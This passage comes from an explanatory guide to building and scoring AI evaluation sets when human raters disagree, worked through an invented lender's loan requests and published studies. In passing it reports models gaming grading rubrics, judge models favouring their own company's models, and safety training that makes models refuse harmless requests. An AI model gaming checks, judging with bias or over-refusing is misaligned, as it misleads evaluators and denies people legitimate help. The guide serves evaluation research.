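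The remaining practical option is to leave some questions unanswered. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k questions stays consistent if it accepts only answers with more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. The lender has three questions (documented, temporary, grant), so an answer needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which on a panel of three means all three. The lender could then label its 140 unanimous requests and leave the other 60 open until somebody had the authority and time to rule on them.

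## Turning rulings into rules and precedents

A ruling with a written reason can settle later cases as well as the current one. The lender can change its written policy to reflect the ruling, or staff can treat the ruling as a precedent, a past decision that guides similar ones. A majority vote or a statistical model labels only the cases it is applied to.

### A dispute about seasonal work

In the invented example, one of the lender's 18 disputes over unclear rules concerns a hotel cook. The hotel closes every winter, and in December the cook asks to postpone three payments. The employer confirms in a letter that the cook will return to work on 1 March. The engineer and the policy specialist granted the request because the unemployment will end on a known date. The compliance specialist refused it because the loss of income, and so the hardship, returns every year. When the coordinator asked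 all three to apply each reading of "temporary" in turn, they agreed with each other both times.

Five contested requests depend on the same question, and only the compliance specialist refused them. The head of lending policy rules on all five at once, and the coordinator records the ruling.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Is a lay-off temporary if it happens every year? |
| Ruling | Yes, if the borrower will return to work within three months of the request |
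| Reason | A postponement can cover a short gap in income, however often the gap occurs |
| Facts that mattered | The request of 10 December, the employer's letter, the return date of 1 March |
| Facts held irrelevant | Lay-offs in earlier winters, the borrower's trade |
| Rule applied | "Temporary" |
| Dissent | Compliance specialist: a borrower who needs help every winter may be unable to afford the loan |
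| Owner | Head of lending policy |
| Date and policy version | 12 January, version 1 |

Three of the five borrowers had a return date within three months, so their reference label is "grant". The other two had to wait longer, so theirs is "refuse". A majority vote would have labelled all five "grant".

Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* advises teams to name one person who makes the final decision when people disagree about what counts as correct. Each ruling should include the reason for the decision because, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes about courts, the reason informs whoever later uses the case as a precedent. It should also list the facts that were irrelevant to the decision. These are easy to leave out, but without them a rater could refuse to apply a ruling about a cook to a ski instructor because the two borrowers have different jobs. Recording the dissent gives the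 decision-maker something to check later, such as whether seasonal borrowers default more often.

### How far a ruling reaches

A rule applies to every case its wording covers, including cases its author never imagined, while a precedent applies to cases that someone judges to be similar. A borrower can read a rule in advance, and a tester can check it more easily than a precedent. But a precedent is safer when the owner has seen only a few examples, because a bad precedent does less damage than a bad rule.

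A company can also decide separately how widely each precedent applies. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) describes a moderation system developed at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that stores each past case with its label, the reason and a similarity threshold. A case counts as a vote on a new post only if their similarity meets that threshold. Cases in which the harm is only implied get higher thresholds, so they influence fewer posts. The lender's written list of facts that mattered likewise limits which new cases a precedent applies to.

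### Case Law Grounding

The two researchers who wrote *Judgment Sieve* also tested whether past decisions guide people better than written rules. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether to keep or remove comments, and 60 online workers to rate the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. Some saw the relevant written guidelines. Others followed three steps:

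1. Software retrieved the 15 past cases whose text was most similar to the new one.
2. The participant marked which of them were precedents for the new case and which did not apply.
3. The outcomes of the chosen precedents determined the decision.

Chen and Zhang also had a language model carry out both procedures. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with rules.

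| Group whose decisions they tried to match | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

The precedents helped mainly when they were binding. Participants also gave their own final answers after reviewing the past cases, and in the first four groups these were not significantly more accurate than the answers of people who had used the rules. The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where participants' own answers were 20 points more accurate than decisions under the rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community's lenient enforcement explains the reversal, but they did not test this.

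"Accurate" here means matching the group's past decisions, which reflect unwritten habits that its guidelines leave out. A lender that repeated the experiment with its old files would learn how to reproduce its employees' decisions, including the bad ones, so it should use rulings as precedents instead of those files.

Precedents had no such advantage in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, where the reference labels came from people applying Bluesky's written categories. The best model reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with past decisions. The past decisions also made two commercial models 2.7 and 32 times as expensive to run. Some of the precedents were probably wrong, since of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, the annotators judged about one in six to be safe. Together, the two studies suggest that past decisions help most when the real standard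 is unwritten.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) finds that when a model decides requests under written rules, a precedent's facts and its outcome have different effects, and that the sizes of these effects vary by model. A lender that gives its system precedents should therefore test how they affect the system's decisions.

### Rewriting a rule until its readers agree

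A team that prefers rules can test the wording before adopting it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the published principles for Anthropic's Claude models. Five language models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, the judges were unanimous on fewer than half of the conversations.

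The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the judges consider a response compliant,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. If 11 of 12 agree, it is 0.41.

They first left the rules unchanged and wrote 12 instructions for interpreting them, based on the methods courts use to interpret statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. On the five rules that had divided the judges most, entropy was at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction, but the instructions that helped varied from rule to rule.

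The researchers then used one model to simulate 12 interpreters, by reading the rule under each of the 12 instructions, and another to propose new versions of the rule. They kept versions that reduced disagreement. For five rules that had divided the simulated interpreters, average entropy on 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

Some of that agreement may have come from weaker rules. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. The revised version says they must not "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe clearly complies with the revised rule, but it is unclear whether it complied with the original, because it does nothing to oppose cruelty. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change of meaning in the revisions that He et al. selected. He et al. nevertheless warn that consistency does not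 guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

A rule that refuses every request would be perfectly consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that a rule is good. The head of lending policy should therefore approve the final wording, after seeing which labels it would change.

### Loopholes and hidden choices

Detailed rules are easier to exploit. If a return date within three months guarantees a postponement, a friendly employer can give "1 March" as the return date even though the hotel opens in late April. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI training, where models learn to meet the letter of a grading criterion while violating its spirit. Rigid rules can also be too strict for honest people. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that safety training based only on statute-like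 rules can make models brittle, and reports that adding cases made them refuse fewer harmless requests.

But vague wording leaves the choice about seasonal workers to whoever opens the file, so one cook gets a postponement and another does not, and neither can find out why. He et al. point out that the right amount of vagueness depends on who checks the interpretations. A court's interpretation can be appealed, while the AI training methods they examined had no comparable check.

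Detail can also make enforcement milder. In the Bluesky study, adding detailed rules to short category descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged, because the details included exceptions. O'Herlihy and Català found that adding short descriptions to the titles of r/AskReddit's rules made the rules clearer.

The lender can limit loopholes by printing each rule's purpose beside it. An employee who finds a file that meets the wording but seems to defeat the purpose can then send it to the rule's owner. The employee should not refuse the file on their own, since that would bring back the hidden choice.

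### Pinterest's golden set

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company maintains an evaluation set while its policies change. Subject-matter experts label and adjudicate a "golden set" that the company uses to judge ordinary reviewers and language models. Expert labels are expensive, so the set is small, and software helps choose what goes into it.

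The software draws candidates from user reports and from samples of the platform's content. A model then estimates, from a numerical summary of each image, how likely the image is to belong to the existing set. Images with a low probability differ from what the experts have already labelled, so they go to the experts first. Pinterest also sorts images into 256 visual clusters and tracks two figures:

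coverage = clusters with at least one image in the set ÷ 256

divergence = how far the mix of clusters in the set differs from live traffic, from 0 (identical) to 1

A set with high coverage includes many kinds of image, but it may not include many kinds of policy dispute, because two similar photographs can raise different questions. The method also favours unusual images, so a system's raw score on the set does not estimate its accuracy on ordinary traffic. The lender avoided that problem by recording each request's chance of selection.

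Pinterest uses Cohen's kappa to check whether labellers agree with each other. It uses accuracy and related scores to check whether they agree with the experts. If kappa is low, the company reviews the guidelines and training. If kappa is high but accuracy is low, the labellers probably share a misunderstanding, and retraining them on that point is the better remedy.

On adult content, a majority of three ordinary reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer, and the best model and prompt, using GPT-5, was 0.9 points more accurate than a single reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro with one prompt found 22.5 points more of the violating content than the single reviewer, but its false-positive rate was 47.7 points higher. Engineers also use the set to improve prompts by repeatedly changing the wording and testing it. Tian and colleagues do not describe holding back any images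 from this testing, so some of the improvement could come from fitting the prompts to the images in the set.

When the policy changes, the experts relabel the existing set under the new version before anyone changes a prompt or retrains a reviewer. Comparing the old and new labels shows how many items move from allowed to prohibited or back. Pinterest then retests every group of reviewers and every model using only the new labels. Each version of the set is permanent, and each label belongs to one version of the policy.

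Between policy changes, the company runs two further checks on the language model that estimates how common prohibited content is. It scores the model on the newest items to see whether the model is accurate on new kinds of content. It also reruns the same model and prompt on an old version of the set. If that score changes, the likely cause is a technical fault or randomness in the model, because the images and labels are the same.

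Pinterest reports that replacing three human reviewers with a model for this task cut costs more than 30-fold and labelling time tenfold. A companion paper, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), gives reductions of more than tenfold in cost and about fifteenfold in time, so the exact savings are uncertain. The framework is also meant to remove ambiguity from the labels. A lender that adopted the framework would need to add a status for its 18 open requests.

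### When graders change their standard

Raters can change their standards without noticing, whereas policies change on a known date. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners build automatic checks for a language model that extracted well-known names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out many of those criteria by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift.

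Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to pass those in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

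Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants' criteria would have settled if the sessions had allowed more than 40 minutes with the tool, because participants were adapting their criteria to the model's outputs, and a new model would produce different ones.

Much larger data show standards changing over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of unchanged models. The same voters became harsher over time, so new voters with higher standards cannot be the whole explanation. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change, so people still preferred the same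 models even as their standards for an acceptable answer rose.

This matters for a label such as "grant" or "refuse", which depends on how strict the rater is. If all the raters become stricter at the same time, their agreement can stay high. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) warns that such a shift looks exactly like a change in the system under test.

Old cases can reveal the shift. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's harshness from votes on other unchanged models, and correcting for it reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a simpler correction for numerical ratings. People rated the same control idea in two rounds, and the researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of it from that person's later ratings. The lender can't do this because its labels are grants and refusals, but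 it can slip 20 old requests into every new round of labelling. If raters refuse many that they used to grant, the lender should find out why before using the new labels.

### Learning from outputs without copying them

Some changes of standard are improvements. Suppose the lender's system grants a request based on an unsigned letter from an employer, and the tester realises that the policy doesn't say whether unsigned letters count. If the head of lending policy decides to accept such letters because employers often send them by email, the standard has improved. But accepting them because the system always does and would be expensive to change only fits the lender's labels to the system.

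The new label is "grant" in both cases, so only the owner's reason for it can distinguish them. The owner should be able to give a reason that doesn't mention the system, and should apply that reason to every request with an unsigned letter, including those the system refused.

The choice of cases to review can also bias the labels. If reviewers recheck only the settled requests that the system got wrong, every switch between "grant" and "refuse" will raise its score. Switching five labels in a set of 182 would add 2.7 percentage points, even if the reviewers switched them only because they found the system's explanations persuasive. They should also review an equal number of requests that the system got right, without seeing its answers.

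### Updating the evaluation set

When a rule changes, the lender works through these steps:

1. The owner writes the new wording, its purpose and the date it takes effect.
2. The coordinator finds the requests it could affect, by the rule cited in the ruling records and by searching the files. A keyword search for "seasonal" would miss a letter saying that the hotel shuts for the winter, so the coordinator also searches for files similar to known examples, as Lu and colleagues do.
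3. Two people relabel those requests independently, without seeing any system's answers. They also relabel a random sample of the others, in case the search missed some.
4. The coordinator publishes a new version of the set and keeps the old one unchanged.
5. The tester scores earlier systems against the new version.

Developers never see the 200 requests. They get the policy and a separate practice set, drawn from the 4,800 requests that the lender left in its files. The lender also uses practice requests to illustrate its rulings, because publishing its ruling on the cook's request would reveal the answer to a test case.

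Relabelling takes time, but outdated labels can cause many errors. Lu and colleagues simulated a policy revision by adding four exemptions, which changed the labels of 10,000 out of 50,000 posts. After they updated the stored cases, their system's average precision, the share of its labels that were correct, fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. Precision fell from 64.9% to 54.1% for a language model that kept using the old cases as examples.

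The lender now amends its policy to include its ruling on seasonal work, before the full revision that will deal with borrowers' own signed statements. The amendment reads: "A lay-off with a written date of return is temporary if that date is within three months of the request, even if the borrower loses work every year."

The ruling covered seasonal work, but the amendment covers any lay-off with a return date. The coordinator finds 15 such requests in the set. Nine involve seasonal work (the five contested requests and four on which the raters had agreed), and their labels stay the same. The other six come from borrowers in year-round jobs, and two of these borrowers are factory workers who will return after four months. All three raters had granted both workers' requests, but the amendment requires a refusal.

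The head of lending policy keeps the amendment's general wording, because limiting it to seasonal work would give a factory worker a postponement for a four-month gap but deny one to a cook. Version 2 changes the two labels from "grant" to "refuse". The amendment does not cover requests without a written date, and it does not settle how certain a predicted recovery must be or whether a signed statement is enough. The set therefore still has 182 settled requests and 18 open ones.

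If an earlier system granted both factory workers' requests, its score on the settled requests falls by 1.1 percentage points, even though its answers haven't changed. The lender should report both scores, because only the version 1 score measures how well the system followed the policy in force when it gave those answers. If the system reads the policy text before deciding, the tester should also run it again with the amendment, since its stored answers can't show whether it would follow the new rule.

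## Scoring a system on settled and open cases

In this invented example, the lender now tests two AI systems on the 182 settled and 18 open requests in version 2 of its evaluation set. Of the open requests, 14 have two defensible answers and four have too few facts. Both systems can grant a request, refuse it or refer it to a person. System A is right on 164 of the settled requests and system B on 160. Which system gets the higher total depends on how the 18 open requests are scored.

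### Five ways to score an open case

For each of the 18 open requests, at least two of the three raters had wanted to grant it. System A grants six of them, refuses nine and refers three that lack facts. System B grants 14 and refuses four. Neither system refers any other request.

| Treatment of the 18 open requests | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 164 of 182 (90.1%) | 160 of 182 (87.9%) |
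| Force the majority label | 170 of 200 (85.0%) | 174 of 200 (87.0%) |
| Give credit by the share of raters who agree | 171.0 of 200 (85.5%) | 170.7 of 200 (85.3%) |
| Accept either answer on 14, only referral on four | 181 of 200 (90.5%) | 174 of 200 (87.0%) |
| Accept only referral on all 18 | 167 of 200 (83.5%) | 160 of 200 (80.0%) |

Dropping the open cases is simple and common. *Ontology for Policing* (2026), which tests a system that finds details in police reports, counts matches only where the human reviewers had a clear majority. It also reports how often they had none, so readers can see how much the score leaves out. But a system's behavior on the dropped cases has no effect on its score, and its developers gain whenever one of its errors is reclassified as open. If system A's developers persuaded the lender that five of its 18 errors were really open cases, its score would rise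 from 90.1% to 92.7%.

With majority labels, B scores higher only because it grants doubtful requests more often. A system that granted all 18 without reading them would match every label. A's referrals also count as errors for three requests that nobody could decide from the file.

Scoring each answer by the share of raters who gave it seems fairer, though a system still scores highest by always giving the majority answer. On each of these requests, a grant scores two-thirds of a point and a refusal one-third, which makes the two systems almost equal. The tester could instead run the system repeatedly on each request and penalise the difference between its split and the raters' split. A system would then score best by granting the same request two times out of three, which is reasonable for simulating a crowd but not for deciding on someone's loan.

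Accepting either defensible answer gives each system 14 points, so those requests can't be used to compare quality. Random answers would also get all 14, and so would a system that granted salaried borrowers' requests and refused everyone else's. A's lead of seven comes entirely from the settled requests (four) and the referrals (three). Accepting either answer also inflates every system's score. If half of a set had two defensible answers, a system that was right on 80% of the other half would score 90%.

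Requiring systems to refer files that are too thin rewards them for noticing the missing facts, but a system could exploit the rule by referring everything. The proposed gate for automation at Reddit has a similar drawback, since each community it excludes leaves more work for human moderators. The lender should therefore also count referrals on settled requests, which don't need them. System A referred none of the settled requests and three of the four that lacked facts. With only four such requests, though, System A's true referral rate on such files could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

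### Uncertain labels in dermatology

A tester can also score a system against a probability for each label. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues developed a method for this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023), using photographs of skin conditions. Dermatologists had ranked possible diagnoses for each photograph, and earlier work had merged their rankings by a fixed formula and treated the top diagnosis as correct.

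The researchers separate annotation uncertainty, which more or better-trained annotators could reduce, from inherent uncertainty, which remains because the photograph does not contain enough information. Their model draws many sets of "plausibilities", each a possible distribution over the diagnoses, that fit the experts' answers. Two figures follow from these draws:

- Annotation certainty is the share of draws in which the most common top diagnosis comes first.
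- Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is the share of draws in which the system's answer comes first, averaged over all cases.

The results depend on how far the tester trusts the raters, which the model takes as an input. In a simple version for the lender, suppose two raters would grant a request and one would refuse it. If the lender starts with no view about how its wider staff would divide, there is a 69% chance that most of them would grant it, so a system scores 0.69 for answering "grant" and 0.31 for "refuse". If the lender instead trusts each rater as much as ten independent ones, "grant" scores 0.96.

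Stutz and colleagues found that the fixed formula considerably overestimated the performance of dermatology systems. Scores also changed by several percentage points depending on how reliable the annotators were assumed to be, which was enough to affect which model a tester would choose. Bonagiri and colleagues later used similar graded credit to rank AI systems.

Graded credit suits a photograph with one true diagnosis that nobody can be sure of. It doesn't suit the lender's 14 requests with two defensible answers, because assigning "grant" a probability of 0.69 would give it more credit than "refuse" when the policy supports both. Graded credit would be more useful to a lender that had no time for rulings and had to score systems against its raters' first labels.

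### Comparing the system with a person

A score of 90% could be poor if a careful employee would get 99%, or excellent if the employee would get 80%. The comparison is harder than it looks, particularly on disputed cases. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined it for judge models that rate software. Their data came from three earlier studies:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, each with three human ratings
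- 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to changes in code, each with six ratings
- 124 pieces of Java code, each with nine ratings for readability

The researchers grouped the items by how closely the human raters agreed. They then used Krippendorff's alpha to compare the best judge model from each earlier study with people. The table shows the results for GPT-4 when rating how well a commit message explains the reason for a change. The pooled rating is the median of the six human ratings.

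| Spread of the six human ratings | Messages | GPT-4 with the pooled rating | Raters with one another | Held-out rater with the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One point | 115 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Two points or more | 200 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| All messages | 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Testers often compare the judge's agreement with the pooled rating to the raters' agreement with one another. This comparison unfairly favors the judge because the pooled rating is a median, which smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than another person's rating. On the most disputed messages, the comparison makes GPT-4 seem far better than people, at 0.63 against 0.40.

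The held-out human baseline corrects for this. The tester sets aside each rater in turn and compares that person's ratings with the median of the others. On the same messages the baseline is 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 is not statistically significant. Over all 400 messages, the held-out rater does slightly better than GPT-4.

He and colleagues also treated GPT-4 as a seventh rater and compared it with each person individually. It kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 on the disputed messages, so the correction did not remove all signs of an advantage. But across all items in the three datasets, the original judges scored below the held-out baseline on every criterion. Three newer models and two methods that combine several AI agents did not consistently improve the results, although stronger models have come out since.

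### Why disputed items make people look bad

Selecting items by human disagreement also distorts scores, as the lender's labels show most clearly. If two of the three raters agree on a contested request, the third must have disagreed, or the request would not be contested. A held-out rater scored against the other two is therefore wrong on every such request, while a coin flip would be right on half of them. The coin scores higher because the requests were selected using the rater's answers and not the coin's.

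The researchers checked for this effect in the code summaries. On the few summaries where all three raters gave different content scores, GPT-4-turbo beat the held-out baseline by 0.43 for both Java and Python. In the check, one human rater took the judge's place, and disagreement between the other two determined which summaries counted as disputed. The human judge had a similar lead, 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries against the same two raters. Its apparent advantage is therefore not evidence that it judges disputed summaries better than people do.

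With six or more raters, a tester can use three to identify the disputed items and three others to score the system. Doing this for the disputed commit messages reduced GPT-4's lead to 0.03.

The lender has too few raters for that. Its raters also helped create the reference labels, so each of them automatically matches nearly all the labels on the unanimous requests. The lender therefore asks a lending officer who took no part in the labelling or the rulings to decide the same requests under the same version of the policy. In the invented example, the officer matches 166 of the 182 settled labels, two more than system A. But one officer is a weak baseline, because a second might do noticeably better or worse.

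### Human-Ceiling Agreement

He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement for readers who need a single number. A score of 0 means the judge is no closer to the human ratings than random scoring, and 1 means it is as close to them as the raters are to one another. The random scorer draws its scores in the proportions people used across the whole dataset.

For each item, the tester calculates the average distance between two human ratings, between the judge's score and a human rating, and between a random score and a human rating. Then:

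weight = random distance − human distance, or 0 if this is negative

Human-Ceiling Agreement = sum of weight × (random distance − judge distance) ÷ sum of weight × (random distance − human distance)

Their worked example has three items on a scale from 1 to 5, with all five scores equally common overall. The judge gives each of the first two items a 4.

| Human ratings | Human distance | Random distance | Weight | Judge distance |
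|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Not needed |

(2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) ÷ (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60

The judge has closed 60% of the gap between random scoring and human agreement. The third item is excluded because the raters' scores differ more from one another than from a random score. GPT-4 scored 0.87 on explaining the reason for a change, and QwQ-32B scored 0.91. Some scores for code readability were above 1, but the researchers warn that this only means the judge was closer to the human ratings than the raters were to one another, not necessarily that it judged the code better.

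The measure would work badly for the lender. With three raters and two possible labels, any split gives a request a weight of zero, so the score would leave out all 60 contested requests, including the 42 that the lender has since settled. The measure was designed for ratings on a scale, where two people can nearly agree.

### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

A lender might also want a model to label new cases in place of one of its employees. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding whether to do this. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items that they have labelled.

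1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same answer as the model, and what share gave the same answer as the annotator left out.
2. Count how often the model did at least as well as that annotator, and how often the annotator did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus an allowance for the model's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
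4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On nine of the ten datasets tested, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Results varied with the question. On photographs of skin lesions, for example, every model passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape.

The test assumes that the annotators' collective view is close to the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels, the best possible judge always repeats the majority vote. At the lender, such a model would beat the compliance specialist on all 24 requests that only the specialist refused, even where a legal duty required the refusal. The allowance also seems generous for loan decisions, and the researchers say that high-stakes uses can set a stricter standard. They also warn that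 a model can pass because the human annotators are poor, so testers should always report how well the annotators agree.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. The test replaces one of several human labels on each item with the model's label and checks how the panel's agreement changes. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%, so the lender's alpha could fall from 0.58 to about 0.54. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompt.

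Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that the raters share little judgment for the model to preserve. They also note that a model can pass without being aligned with a smaller group of annotators. Neither test shows the lender whether its loan system applies the policy correctly, because both measure agreement with the raters, not with the rulings.

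### How the choice of expert changes the score

The four requests that lack facts test whether a system detects that it has too little information, a question medical researchers have also faced. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, removed the second half of the user's last message from each of 50 health conversations and had four models answer the shortened versions. A good response stated that information was missing, asked for it or expressed suitable uncertainty, while a bad one answered confidently as if nothing were missing.

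Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the responses without knowing which model had written them. The four models also served as judges.

| Grader | Responses accepted | Difference from strict clinician | Difference from lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict clinician | 52% | – | −18 points |
| Lenient clinician | 70% | +18 points | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
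| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |

One clinician rated about half of the responses safe, while the other rated 70% of the same responses safe. All four judge models were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Even among the 31 responses that all four models accepted, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter.

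The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.5 was overconfident in 14% of its responses to all 50 conversations when it judged itself, the second-best result, but in 30% when the other three models judged it, close to the worst. Afrasyab estimates that part of this gap comes from GPT-5.5's general leniency as a judge, and part from judges' tendency to favour models from their own company. The data include only one model per company, so they cannot show whether the company or the particular model matters.

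The experiment's shortened conversations have flaws that also affect the clinicians' grades. Afrasyab audited the 33 different shortened conversations behind the graded sample and found that 14 could still be answered and that most of the cuts fell in the middle of a word. But the judges scored responses even further above the clinicians' consensus when important clinical information really was missing.

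*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) shows how to report such differences instead of using a single reference that hides them. It estimates how much of $102.2 billion in private grants to US universities was for research, based on the short descriptions of purpose that donors wrote on tax forms. Language models labelled more than 120,000 different descriptions. Three people independently judged whether each description in a sample of 651 named research as the purpose, and all three agreed on 77% of them. They then discussed the other 152 and reached a unanimous decision on each.

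Koomullil recomputed the results with each person's labels as the reference. The last two columns show how much of the money an office could classify using machine labels alone, under a rule meant to keep the error below 5% or 10% of the dollars accepted.

| Reference labels | Research grants | Accepted at 5% error | Accepted at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | $11.3 billion | 79.9% | 92.5% |
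| Reader 2 | $10.1 billion | 0% | 87.6% |
| Reader 3 | $14.0 billion | 0% | 85.1% |
| Majority | $11.6 billion | 85.7% | 97.2% |
| Adjudicated | $13.5 billion | 79.8% | 100% |

The readers' totals differ by almost $4 billion, while the 95% interval around the adjudicated total is about $1.4 billion wide. That interval accounts for the uncertainty from sampling texts, but not for the choice of reader. At a 5% error target, an office could automate most of the work or none of it, depending on which reader it trusted.

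Some conclusions held under every set of labels. For example, a method for choosing which texts a person should check next always did better than the usual sampling method. Adjudication also gave different results from a majority vote. Of the 84 texts that only one of the three readers had called research, the group settled on research for 46. Koomullil treats the adjudicated labels as one reading of the instructions, since the readers could see their first answers and recorded no reasons.

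The lender can recompute its results in the same way. It should keep its rulings on the 182 settled requests, because a rater who overlooked a page was not interpreting the policy differently. On the 18 open requests, it can use each rater's first label in turn.

| Labels used for the open requests | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 170 | 173 |
| Policy specialist | 169 | 173 |
| Compliance specialist | 174 | 166 |

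System B leads under two raters and system A under the third. These are the views of three employees, not of three professions.

### What to report

A single total would hide most of these differences, so the lender reports the following table with 95% intervals, the policy version and the date.

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Settled requests right | 164 of 182, 90% (85–94%) | 160 of 182, 88% (82–92%) |
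| Lending officer on the same requests | 166 of 182, 91% | 166 of 182, 91% |
| Wrong refusals | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong grants | 4 | 16 |
| Settled requests referred | 0 | 0 |
| Open with two defensible answers | 6 granted, 8 refused | 11 granted, 3 refused |
| Open with too few facts | 3 of 4 referred | 0 of 4 referred |
| Total under each rater's labels | 169 to 174 | 166 to 173 |

For the 14 requests with two defensible answers, the results show how many the system granted and how many it refused, without scoring either answer as correct. These counts still matter to the head of lending policy, who may not want a system that refuses most of the borrowers the policy would allow it to help.

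Because both systems decided the same requests, the lender should compare them request by request. Suppose A alone was right on 12 settled requests and B alone was right on eight. A's lead is 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2.6 to +7.0. Two equally accurate systems that disagreed on 20 requests would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The lender can't conclude from this test that A is more accurate.

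The systems differ much more clearly in the kinds of errors they make than in their totals. A's errors are mostly refusals of requests it should grant, and B's are mostly grants of requests it should refuse. If the two kinds of error count equally, A does slightly better. If a wrong refusal counts three times as much as a wrong grant, A's weighted error total is 14 × 3 + 4 = 46 and B's is 6 × 3 + 16 = 34. B becomes the better choice once a wrong refusal counts more than 1.5 times as much as a wrong grant.

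The cost of an error can also depend on the size of the case. Koomullil's readers agreed on 77% of the texts, but those texts accounted for 91% of the grant money because the readers disagreed mostly about smaller grants. The lender could weight each error by the payments at stake, but missing a $200 payment may hurt a poor borrower more than missing a $2,000 payment hurts a rich one. The head of lending policy should set the costs before seeing either system's results, because someone who prefers one system could choose a cost ratio that makes it win.

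## Testing whether a system is consistent where humans disagree

In the invented example, the lender's system A granted six of the 14 requests where either answer was defensible and refused the other eight. Each decision is acceptable on its own, but A may still treat borrowers unfairly, for example if it would grant a refused request that was submitted again tomorrow, or if it refused one because of the borrower's spelling. The lender can test for this by comparing A's answers with one another, without deciding which answers are right.

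### Five kinds of consistency

A system can be consistent in one way and inconsistent in another, so each kind of consistency needs its own test.

| Kind | Test | What a person must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Submit the same file several times | Nothing |
| Irrelevant changes | Change a detail such as the borrower's name | Whether the policy treats the detail as irrelevant |
| Like cases | Compare the answers to two real files with the same relevant facts | Which facts are relevant |
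| Precedents | Submit a new request that a recorded ruling covers | Whether the ruling covers it |
| Logical coherence | Check that related answers do not contradict each other | Sometimes, which way a fact counts |

None of these tests needs a reference label for the request. If a system grants a request from Anna and refuses an identical one from Omar, it has treated them differently, whether the policy supports granting, refusing or both.

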